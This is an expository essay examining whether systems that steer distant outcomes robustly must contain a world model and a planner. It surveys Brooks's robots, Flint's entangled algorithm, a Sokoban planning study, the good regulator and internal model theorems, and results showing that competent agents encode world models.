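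Some of Brooks's critics took this to mean that a robot should have no representations at all. A 2020 retrospective with the same title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint about that criticism. He was objecting to the standard approach in artificial intelligence, in which the machine keeps an objective model of the world and identifies and tracks each separate object in it. In the terms used here, Brooks was arguing against a separate, central model, though his robots' actions still carried plenty of information about the chairs.

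Sensors can only detect the present state of the world, and only the parts within their reach. A robot can look to see where a chair is, but it can't look to see where the chair would be if the robot pushed it. Similarly, the host can't look from Leeds to see what the restaurant will be like tomorrow night.

Steering at a distance may not always require a model, though. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient reaches a place it couldn't sense from where it started, because the sugar forms a trail and the local concentration at every point is enough to determine the next move. A hiker can cross a country in the same way, following signposts from village to village without ever having seen a map. Both fail when the trail is broken. If somebody turns a signpost round, the hiker walks the wrong way, and if the gradient leads into a dead end, the bacterium stays there. So the need for a model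 seems to come from distance combined with unforeseen disturbance, since distance alone doesn't create that need when the surroundings supply directions.

### Flint's entangled algorithm

The governor and Brooks's robots are simple enough that we can see there is no planner in them. It is harder to tell when a system does everything an agent should do but its parts are mixed together. Alex Flint described one such system in a comment under Wentworth's post. He starts with an ordinary agent that explicitly builds a world model and then searches for a plan. It does both by some kind of gradient descent, a method that improves an answer through many small adjustments, each in the direction that helps most. He then rearranges the work so that the agent never has a settled model of the world.

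The new algorithm starts with any plan and repeats three steps. It draws possible world models at random. It scores each by how well it fits what the agent has observed. Then it nudges the plan in the direction that would improve it under each model, with bigger nudges for models that scored better. It can then discard the models and draw new ones.

Suppose the host has to decide how many minutes to allow for the taxi from the airport to the restaurant, and being early is as bad as being late. Her possible world models put the journey at 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and her experience of earlier journeys gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Her first plan is to allow 10 minutes, which is 10, 20 or 30 minutes too short, depending on the model. The weighted average of these shortfalls is 20 minutes. If she adds a tenth of the average shortfall in each round, the plan moves to 12 minutes, then to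 13.8. After fifty rounds it is within a few seconds of 30 minutes. She would have chosen 30 minutes if she had worked out the average journey time before planning, but with this method she never writes down what she believes about the journey.

(This version uses all three models in every round. With random draws the plan would jump about, and the nudges would have to shrink over time for it to settle.)

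Flint claims that his algorithm converges to the same plan as an agent that first computes a full probability distribution over world models and then plans with it, though he concedes that his algorithm will generally take more computation. Someone who had only the machine code might find it very hard to tell the modelling from the planning, and would never find the agent's overall beliefs stored in memory. Flint concludes that the best agents don't all keep modelling and planning separate, because for every agent that does, there is another that mixes them and reaches the same plan, given enough time.

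Altair's cap on description length doesn't help here, because Flint's three steps can be described briefly. A cap on computing time would be more relevant.

It is less clear that the algorithm lacks a world model. One reader asked how it could use the models without creating them. It does create them, but only briefly. We could also group the parts that draw and score the models into one component, which takes in observations, takes the current plan as a query, and returns the direction in which to improve the plan. That is close to what Wentworth asks of a world model, and the current plan is stored separately, outside the component. So the algorithm as written shows that an agent needn't store its beliefs, which is weaker than showing that it has no world model. Flint suspects that he could intertwine the parts further, until nobody could objectively say that the algorithm was forming a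 world model, but he doesn't construct such an algorithm.

### Would efficiency pull the parts apart?

Flint thought the most interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version of his algorithm has to separate modelling from planning. Nobody in the discussion offered one, but there are reasons to expect a similar result, at least under some conditions.

Drawing models at random takes a lot of computation. If the agent's observations settle thirty independent yes-or-no facts about the world, only about one random model in a billion will get them all right. The rest get almost no weight, so nearly all the computation is wasted. The algorithm has to repeat this search for every nudge, while an agent that keeps the good model has to find it only once.

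Keeping the model is even more useful when the goal changes. A town with 1,000 junctions has nearly a million pairs of starting point and destination. A driver who goes everywhere in town is much better off with one map than with a separate route for each pair, and the map is also easier to correct. Wentworth's definition requires the planner to accept a broad range of goals, which is when a reusable model is worth having.

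If the goal never changes, efficiency favors combining the parts. Van Gelder's computational governor has separate parts, but it needs sensors and a processor to do what Watt's does with two balls on a spindle. Similarly, a bus driver who drives only one route has little use for a map. So efficiency probably forces the parts to separate only in systems that pursue many different goals or have to keep revising what they know. The conjecture assumes only that a system robustly reaches one target region. Anyone using this argument must also show that reaching one distant target involves many smaller goals along the way, such as finding another flight when the first is cancelled. That is plausible when the disturbances are unforeseen.

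Flint also gave an example of efficiency producing the separation. A computer sends out simple robots to collect some resource, and each day it makes more robots like the ones that did best the day before. It is hard to find a world model or a planner in this arrangement, and if they exist, they are spread over the whole of it. Progress is also slow. To speed it up, the computer starts recording video from the robots and trains a predictor of how well any given robot design would do. It then searches for designs with good predictions. The predictor is clearly a world model, and the search is clearly a planner.

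Flint didn't take this as proof that every efficient system ends up with a world model and a planner. The people who improved the robots were engineers, and engineers like this architecture. He suspects it is just one way to organise information for action, and he isn't sure that natural processes use it.

He also pointed out that a system can have a world model and a planner and still steer badly. He could run a very general modelling and planning program on his own computer and connect it to real sensors and motors, but it would be far too slow to do anything interesting. This doesn't count against the conjecture, which is only that systems that steer well have both parts.

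### Planning in a trained network

All these cases rest on thought experiments or on machines simple enough to understand by looking at them. Trained neural networks are too complex for that. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a planner inside a network whose designers hadn't built one in.

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible, and thinking ahead helps. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. It learned by reinforcement, over 250 million moves. It does three rounds of internal computation before every move, and its memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

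Earlier work had shown that networks of this type behave like planners. They beat some systems that have explicit models, and they solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way, so Bush and colleagues set a structural test. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when choosing its actions. The network must predict consequences somehow, but it doesn't need the explicit world model that is usually required.

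They guessed that the network would keep its plan square by square. For each square, it might represent the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never" if either won't happen. They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the network's memory. A probe given one square has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can't solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the bare board. Giving them the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

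The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. These grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the arrows matched what it eventually did more closely.

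The network might still not use any of this. To test that, the researchers built puzzles with a short and a long solution. Some gave the player two routes to the part of the board with the boxes, and others gave a box two routes to its target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its memory by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They did this in 200 puzzles of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An attempt counted as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of about the same strength.

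| Success rate when altering | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the player's route, patterns from the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| the player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| the box's route, patterns from the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| the box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest in the third layer, where the right patterns redirected the box in about four out of five puzzles and random ones almost never did. The evidence for boxes is much weaker in the first layer. Random patterns also redirected the player surprisingly often, though their success rate varied greatly from one pattern to the next.

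This is much better evidence of a planner than good play could be. It resembles closing a street and seeing whether the taxi driver's routes change. The claim that the network evaluates its plans has the weakest support, since it rests mostly on examples in which the arrows change course and a human observer can see why they should. Bush and colleagues also picked a type of network that already behaved like a planner, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such networks are. They report similar evidence from a simplified version of Pac-Man and from a network with a different design, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

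The experiment also falls some way short of showing a planner that meets Wentworth's definition. Nobody checked whether a Markov blanket separates the planner from the rest of the network, and the plan appears in all three layers. The network can handle some changes to its task, since the researchers found it forming plans on boards with extra boxes and on boards where walls appeared and disappeared, but its goal is always to get boxes onto targets. The researchers also found no world model that the planner could query separately. The arrows that show where the player intends to push a box also show where the network predicts the box will go, so the same numbers seem to represent both the plan and the prediction.

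## Arguments and theorems that competence requires a model

Bush and colleagues found signs of a planner inside one network, of a type that already behaved as though it had one. The conjecture covers almost every system that steers robustly, and nobody will inspect them all, so the conjecture's defenders need a general argument.

### The informal argument

People who find the conjecture plausible usually have something like this in mind:

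1. A system that robustly steers a distant part of the world has to respond well to many disturbances that nobody foresaw.
2. No system of limited size can store a separate response to each of them.
3. It must therefore work out at least some of its responses when the disturbances occur.
4. Working out a response takes a world model, to predict what each possible response would lead to, and a planner, to find one that leads to the target.

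The first premise is hard to dispute if "robustly" includes unforeseen disturbances, which it probably should. The second follows from the same counting argument that rules out giant look-up tables.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because there are compact ways to produce a suitable response without a model. A thermostat copes with open windows, cold nights and dozens of other causes that its makers never thought of. They all lower the temperature, so the thermostat can deal with them using one short rule, without predicting anything. Trial and error also works without a model. Someone with twenty keys can open a door by trying each one, without knowing anything about locks.

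The first alternative, feedback, needs a signal that shows which way the target lies. The second, trial and error, needs quick results and failures with minor consequences. These conditions are harder to meet when the target is distant. For example, the host can't put a guest on ten different flights to see which one reaches Lisbon. So premise 4 becomes more plausible as the target gets further away, but that doesn't make it true, since some distant targets do provide such a signal or allow many attempts with minor consequences for failure.

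A further argument for the planner, made by Wentworth, is that it accepts a broad range of goals, which can include its own sub-goals. A compact system that has to work out its responses might instead use a large collection of short rules. To get a guest from Leeds to the restaurant, for example, the host has to get him to an airport, then to Lisbon, then across the city, and each leg is a smaller problem of the same kind. A procedure that can plan any journey can plan every leg, and can plan the detour when the trams are on strike. Without it, the host would need separate rules for trains, planes and trams, and more rules for strikes. If storage is limited, one general procedure has the advantage because it takes up less space than a growing number of special rules. Wentworth expects this kind of reuse to be a large part of why trained systems would end up with a planner.

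The argument that competence requires a model seems right for systems whose work breaks down into many different sub-problems. It is much weaker when the same sub-problem keeps coming up. A river, for example, reaches the sea by repeatedly flowing to slightly lower ground.

Nearly all the theorems people cite to support the conjecture are about the first half of premise 4, the need for a world model.

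### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, observed that designers of regulators had treated modelling the system as optional, and claimed to prove that it is necessary. Alfred Harwood, a researcher at Dovetail, notes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) that other works have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, though people still debate whether it shows what it claims. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

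The theorem has three variables: the state of the system, the regulator's action and the outcome that follows from both. A good regulator is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\,\log_2 P(z)$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible outcomes.

Suppose a caretaker can set a boiler to low or high, and half the nights are cold and half are mild. On a cold night, high brings the building to 20 degrees and low to 14. On a mild night, low brings it to 20 and high to 26. If he tosses a coin each evening to choose the setting, the building is at 20 degrees half the time, at 14 a quarter of the time and at 26 a quarter of the time, so its temperature has 1.5 bits of entropy. If he chooses high on cold nights and low on mild ones, the building is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

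The main step of the proof is to show that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. If it did, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The only randomness left is between actions with the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby dismiss as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in a given state, and they call this mapping from states to actions a model.

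The theorem's idea of a model is very undemanding. If the caretaker moved to a cellar so well insulated that the low setting gave 20 degrees on any night, he could set the boiler to low and never look outside again. He would still count as having a model of the weather, because he does one definite thing on cold nights and one definite thing on mild nights, even though it is the same thing. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Finally, predictable outcomes needn't be good. If the boiler breaks and the cellar stays at 9 degrees all winter, the entropy is zero again.

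Wentworth first made some modest repairs, letting the regulator see only data about the state, which may be incomplete, and replacing low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that uses the data to work out how probable each state is, forgets the data, and acts on the probabilities. (Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows some randomness in how the outcome follows from the state and the action.) But the equivalence is only behavioural, so the real regulator might go straight from data to action without working out any probabilities.

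Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life, the field that builds and simulates simple organisms, has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They then show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. This preserves Conant and Ashby's slogan, but the model is in the observer's interpretation, so the result can't be used to find out what the agent contains.

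### When memory forces a model

Wentworth's main repair reaches a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure. He assumes that the regulator receives information at two separate times and has to remember whatever it will need from the first batch.

A night watchman walks round a building with eight doors at eight o'clock and sees which are locked. At midnight, he gets a message telling him which door to leave by, and if that door is locked he must fetch the key first. If he knew in advance that it would be the third door, he would only have to remember one bit, but it could be any of them, so he has to remember whether each of the eight is locked. He also saw the colour of each door and a cat on the stairs, but these won't help him at midnight, so if his memory is limited he should forget them.

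In general, call the first batch of information $X$, the state of the system $S$ and the regulator's memory $M$. Wentworth shows that $M$ must be equivalent to the probability distribution

$$P(S \mid X)$$

so that two sets of observations leave the same memory exactly when they support the same beliefs about the system. The proof has four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. Its information arrives at different times. It stores as little as it can without losing performance. And the later information can pose many different problems, so that for any two different sets of beliefs, at least one possible message calls for different decisions.

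The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the watchman saw the third door in poor light and thinks it is 70% likely to be unlocked. If he only has to decide whether to try the handle, 70% and 80% lead to the same decision, and he can simply remember "probably unlocked". He needs to remember the figure only if some possible message would make 70% and 80% lead to different decisions. One example is an offer to pay him a pound if the door is unlocked and charge him three if it is locked, which is worth accepting only above 75%.

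Unlike the original theorem, this one is about something inside the regulator. The conjecture's premise mentions only one target region, but the theorem fits the conjecture better than that suggests, because varied disturbances can play the same role as the midnight message. A cancelled flight and a flooded restaurant give the host different problems, and what she remembers about Lisbon has to help her solve whichever one she gets.

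The result still depends heavily on its assumptions. Wentworth assumes a separate memory between the two batches of information, and requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory. One reader of the post took it to mean that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models. That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because training doesn't usually produce perfect decisions or discard every unnecessary bit.

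The watchman's memory records only which doors are probably locked now, not what would happen if he forced one. He doesn't need a planner either. His memory can be in 2⁸ states and there are eight possible messages, so he could look up every action in a table with 2,048 rows.

### The internal model principle

The good regulator theorem treats each state as independent of the one before, as if tonight's weather had nothing to do with last night's. The internal model principle applies to regulators whose environment changes over time according to some rule. The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed it in the 1970s, and engineers usually summarise it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment.

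For example, suppose a heated room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 10 degrees outside, holding the room at 20 takes 1,000 watts. A simple controller might supply 500 watts for every degree the room is below 20. The room then settles at about 18.3 degrees, where it loses and receives 833 watts. It cannot reach 20, because the heater would be off at that temperature.

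An integral controller keeps a running total, $u$, and uses it as the heater's power. Every minute it adjusts the total in proportion to the current error:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + k\,(20 - T_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the room's temperature at minute $t$, and $k$ is a small positive number. The total stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, by which time $u$ has reached 1,000 watts. If the temperature outside drops to zero, the room cools, the total climbs, and the system settles again with the room at 20 degrees and $u$ at 2,000 watts. An engineer who knew how well the walls insulate could calculate the outdoor temperature from the running total.

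When the room is on target, $u$ and the steady weather it compensates for both follow the same rule, which is to stay constant. That shared rule is the "internal model". If the outdoor temperature rises and falls every 24 hours, the running total always lags behind and the room keeps drifting off target. To cancel the drift completely, the controller must contain something that oscillates with a 24-hour period. In general, Francis and Wonham showed that a linear controller must reproduce the dynamics of the disturbances to remove the error entirely and continue to do so when the details of the equipment change slightly.

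The result depends on the last requirement, which is a form of robustness. We could do without the running total by putting a thermometer outside and supplying 100 watts for each degree the outside temperature is below the target. This keeps the room at the target until a draught raises the heat loss to 110 watts per degree. The room then settles at 19.1 degrees, and the controller has no way to correct the error.

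But this robustness is to small changes in the equipment, when the designer already knows the pattern of the disturbances. The integral controller contains one number and the rule "stay the same". It can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody opened a window, and the principle implies that it will fail to cancel the weather's effect if the weather starts to follow a pattern nobody designed for.

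Wonham also gave the principle a more abstract form, which needs only sets and functions. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* and Jose Faustino's *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, both expositions from 2025, examine whether it helps with the agent-like structure problem. In this abstract version, $x$ is a joint state of the controller and its environment. A function $\alpha$ moves the joint state forward one step, and a function $\gamma$ picks out the controller's part. The controller succeeds if the joint state stays within a set of good states.

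The theorem also requires that, while the pair is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, because there is no error to react to. It further requires that any two good states that we label as different eventually lead to different controller behaviour.

It follows that each good state has its own controller state. If two good states shared one, the controller would do the same thing next in both cases, and again after that, and so on for ever. The second condition would then forbid us to call them different. There is also a rule $\beta$ for the controller alone, with

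$$\beta(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$$

so we can predict the controller without looking at the environment, and infer the environment from the controller. A street lamp on a timer works like this. As long as night comes on schedule, anyone who looks at the timer can tell whether it is dark outside.

The lamp example also shows a problem with calling this a model, since the correspondence runs both ways and the night is just as much a model of the timer. A commenter on Harwood's post thought that the theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood roughly agreed, but added that Wonham's real claim is that the assumptions hold for actual working controllers. Harwood also notes that in some systems the second condition merges all the good states into one, so the controller "models" the environment only in the sense that both have a single state.

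In *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Harwood credits the principle with covering how an environment changes as well as its state, but concludes that it isn't a good theorem about agents. For the conjecture, the principle's most serious defect is probably its assumption that the controller runs by itself while things go well. Under that assumption, the whole future follows from the present, so nothing unforeseen can happen within the good states, whereas the informal argument starts from unforeseen events.

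Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that both classic theorems define an internal model so loosely that systems that don't use one still qualify, and so provide no evidence that agents need one. On his account, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use. The caretaker's fixed boiler setting doesn't meet that standard.

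### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model that predicts how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state $s$ the agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the full state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random.

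The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step, or eventually. More complicated goals combine these in sequence, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

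Competence means that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible chance of achieving a goal is 80%, an agent with $\delta = 0.04$ must achieve it at least 76.8% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works or how it was trained.

In the proof, we get information out of the agent by offering it bets. Suppose a hotel robot can press a lift button, and the lift comes half the time, but we don't know this. We ask the robot either to put on a blue cap and have the lift come at most $r$ times in 24 presses, or to put on a red cap and have it come more than $r$ times. The robot can't control the lift, so its best option is to choose the likelier alternative, and the cap shows us its choice. When $r$ is zero, it should wear red, because the lift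 is almost certain to come at least once. When $r$ is 24, it should wear blue. As we raise $r$ from zero one step at a time, the cap changes when $r$ reaches 12, the median number of arrivals. Twelve is half of 24, so we have learned how reliable the lift is without watching it.

We can fill in the whole table by repeating this for every state, action and possible result. Each press uses two levels of depth, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the result, and the cap uses one more, so the 24 presses require goals of depth 49.

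Failures can make our estimate less precise. With $\delta = 0.04$, the robot must choose the likelier alternative whenever the other is less than 96% as likely. At $r = 11$, the lift has a 42% chance of coming at most 11 times and a 58% chance of coming more often, so the robot has to wear red. At $r = 12$ the two figures swap and it has to wear blue, so the change still comes at exactly 12. With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot only has to avoid alternatives that are less than a tenth as likely as the other one. It can wear either cap from $r = 9$ to $r = 14$, so our estimate could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.63.

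Richens and colleagues prove a looser bound that covers every environment of this kind. If the true probability of a transition is $P$, the estimate is never out by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and goals up to depth 50, a failure rate of 0.04 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{49 \times 0.96}} \approx 0.10$$

and a failure rate of 0.9 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{49 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.32$$

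The first agent's policy is guaranteed to narrow the probability to between about 0.4 and 0.6, while the second's narrows it only to between about 0.18 and 0.82. But the second agent's policy would narrow it as much as the first's if the agent kept the same failure rate on goals about 470 links deep. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model in its policy if its performance relative to the best possible stays nearly as high on very long goals.

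The theorem guarantees a good model of the hotel's ordinary business but almost nothing about rare events such as fires. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the first agent's error could be as large as 0.0065, more than six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent needn't learn such transitions. This matters for the conjecture because the disturbances that nobody foresees are often rare.

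### What the experiment adds

A real agent might reliably achieve most goals of a given depth but always fail at a few. Its worst-case failure rate would then be 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make it more competent, and repeated each measurement ten times with retrained agents.

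However long the records were, the agent failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. Quadrupling that depth therefore cut the error by about half. The result probably doesn't depend on the agent being competent at every goal, though a world with 20 states is very small.

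### Agents that only look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, nobody can use its policy to narrow down any transition probability. Suppose the hotel has two lift buttons, and the robot's only goal is for the lift to come at the next press. The robot has to know which button is better, but not by how much, so it presses the same one whether the buttons work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%.

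This supports the intuition that the need for a model comes from looking ahead. The paper also argues that the main theorem leaves no "model-free path" to general agents, and contrasts it with Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world as its own model. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent must have the separate, central model that Brooks objected to. A robot that had memorised the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without such a model.

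The theorem goes further than the coherence theorems in one respect, because Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the real dynamics of the environment. The coherence theorems assign beliefs to a decision-maker whether or not the beliefs are accurate, and Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random.

Its setting is still very different from the host's. It assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing the agent does is irreversible, whereas a missed party can't be undone. The bets also require an agent to repeat the same action many times under identical conditions, which is easy with a lift but hard with a wedding.

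The theorem is also about coping with new goals, whereas robust steering is mostly about coping with changes in the world. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, from 2024, is closer to robust steering. It shows that an agent which can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose two lamps in the hotel corridor always go on and off together. A robot that only has to achieve goals in the hotel as it is doesn't need to know whether the first lamp controls the second or the reverse. It does need to know if it must still achieve its goals after an electrician cuts the wire to one of them.

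### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never acts at random and can see its whole environment. Santiago Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). Cifuentes was interested in random choices because they sometimes make understanding unnecessary. For example, a randomised test can tell whether a number is prime using quite simple facts about arithmetic, while the efficient non-random method relies on deeper mathematics. An agent might conceivably use random choices to avoid learning about its environment.

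A system can't steer distant parts of the world without a world model if its failure rate is below one half. The hotel example shows why the limit is one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its cap picks the likelier alternative half the time, so it achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the lift. A robot with a lower failure rate has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and we can detect this from how often it wears each cap.

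The price is a less accurate model. For $n$ presses, which need goals of depth $2n+1$, Cifuentes bounds the error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

where $P$ is again the transition probability. With 24 presses, a failure rate of 0.04 and a lift that comes half the time, this is about 0.19, against 0.10 for a robot that never chooses at random.

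Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. Written out in full, the goal "at most 12 arrivals in 24 presses" is a list of every sequence of outcomes that satisfies it, almost ten million of them. He shows that goals with only two such sequences to choose between are enough. The theorem therefore applies to less capable agents, though the number of goals they must handle still grows exponentially with depth.

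The assumption that the agent can see its whole environment was the less realistic one, since no host can see all of Lisbon. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent must learn about the parts it can't observe. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partially observed environments, and Nayebi independently extends it to hidden states, agents whose choices involve randomness, and agents that are competent only on average.

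### How much a single goal requires

All these agents can pursue many goals. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent is optimal for just one goal. Their result covers behaviour over time, whereas Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had earlier related information to control for a single action.

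The environment again has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the policy fixes one action for each. The goal is to collect reward, which depends on the state the agent is in. Before seeing the policy, an observer considers every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely. With $N$ states and $m$ actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer

$$N \log_2 m$$

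bits of information about the environment. It makes no difference which states carry the reward, as long as they don't all carry the same amount, and the result holds for all the usual ways of adding up reward over time.

An environment the size of the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 5²⁰ possible policies, about 95 trillion. Each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. This is because swapping the labels of two actions in a single state produces an equally likely environment, whose best policy is the old one with those labels swapped. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but one part in 95 trillion of the possible environments, which provides about 46 bits of information about the environment.

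The policy supplies very little information about this environment, about one bit for every 41 of the 1,900 separate numbers needed to describe its transition probabilities. An optimal agent with one goal has to know which action is best in each state, but it doesn't need to know anything else about what its actions do.

Even the 46-bit figure depends on treating all environments as equally likely. In almost every environment drawn that way, the choice of action matters, because two actions practically never have exactly the same effects. In the everyday world, many choices don't affect the goal, such as which hand the host uses to dial the restaurant, and an agent needs no information to make them. Harwood and colleagues also don't claim that the agent holds the information in any particular form. A list of 20 entries, one action for each state, would hold all of it.

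### The missing planner

None of these theorems establishes that an agent contains a planner. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The memorising robot is the obvious obstacle to proving that it does. Altair's cap on description length would exclude most such robots, but Richens and colleagues' theorem has no cap, and a version with one would still have to show that planning is the only compact alternative. For now, the second half of premise 4 rests on the informal argument about reusing one procedure for many sub-problems.

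The theorems also imply very little about a system with one fixed effect, however far away the effect is. "Eventually reach the sea" is a goal of depth one whether the sea is a metre or a thousand kilometres away, because depth counts sub-goals and ignores distance. At depth one, the bound of Richens and colleagues divides by zero and guarantees nothing, and their theorem about immediate goals doesn't apply to a goal with no deadline. Their method for recovering a model also requires giving the agent new goals and observing how its choices change, which can't be done with a virus.

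## Explosives and steering without observation

Nobody can give a bomb a new goal either, so the theorems about competent agents don't apply to it. A bomb has no map of the street and doesn't search for a plan, but it releases so much energy so quickly that every wall within a certain distance falls, whether brick or timber. If this counts as robust steering, a bomb is a simple counterexample to the conjecture.

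Flint himself doubted the example because a bomb leaves things in a disordered, high-entropy state, which perhaps isn't a small part of their state space. Another commenter under Wentworth's post objected that a bomb does the same thing wherever it is and succeeds by force alone.

### Is rubble a small target?

In physics, the entropy of a rough description such as "rubble" grows with the number of exact particle arrangements that fit it. Far more arrangements of the same bricks look like rubble than like a house. One reader thought this settled the matter, since "high entropy" basically means taking up a large part of the state space.

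That is true of exact arrangements, but the conjecture can't be about those. "All ten guests are in the restaurant" also fits a vast number of exact arrangements, because it doesn't specify how each guest is sitting or where every air molecule is. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, point out that the entropy of an exact description stays constant when each starting state leads to a different end state, as it does in an isolated physical system. The entropy of a coarser description usually rises, even without noise. So nobody can narrow down the exact state of an isolated world as a whole, and by that standard the host in Leeds fails the test along with the bomb.

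With a coarser description, the bomb's target can be very small. If we record only whether each of a street's ten walls is standing, there are 1,024 possible configurations, and "no wall standing" is only one of them.

We can make almost any process look good at steering by choosing a convenient description. If we record where each brick lies, the bomb looks bad at it, because bricks that were in known places could now be anywhere in the street. But Wentworth's account of distance gives us a reason to prefer the coarser description. People in another city can easily find out that the street has been destroyed, while the position of each brick has almost no effect on them.

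The bomb also scores highly in bits of optimisation, provided that the reference distribution is the world without it. If the chance of all ten walls falling down today was one in a million and the bomb makes it practically certain, the bomb scores about 20 bits. Recording the position of every brick can't reduce this figure, because adding detail to a description never lowers the divergence. The score would be low if we treated every arrangement of bricks as equally likely, since nearly all of them are rubble, but a street without a bomb doesn't behave like that. So the first objection is weak.

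Heat sterilisation avoids the objection. A cannery in Leeds seals beans into tins and heats them for long enough to kill any bacteria inside. Before heating, each of 20 tins might or might not contain live bacteria, which makes just over a million possible combinations. Heating leaves only one, in which no tin contains live bacteria. The cannery monitors the temperature, but it gives every tin the same treatment without checking for bacteria. The result is narrow and useful, and it can also be distant, since the beans will still be sterile two years later on a shelf in Lisbon.

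The cannery's process works however many bacteria are in each tin, but it can't correct for anything that happens later. If a forklift punctures a tin in Lisbon, nobody in Leeds does anything about it. The beans last only because the tin shields them from nearly everything, which makes their preservation the kind of target Ruthenis wanted to exclude. A bomb has the same limitation. It can flatten an archive however thick the walls are, but if somebody moved the documents out the day before, it will still flatten the empty building.

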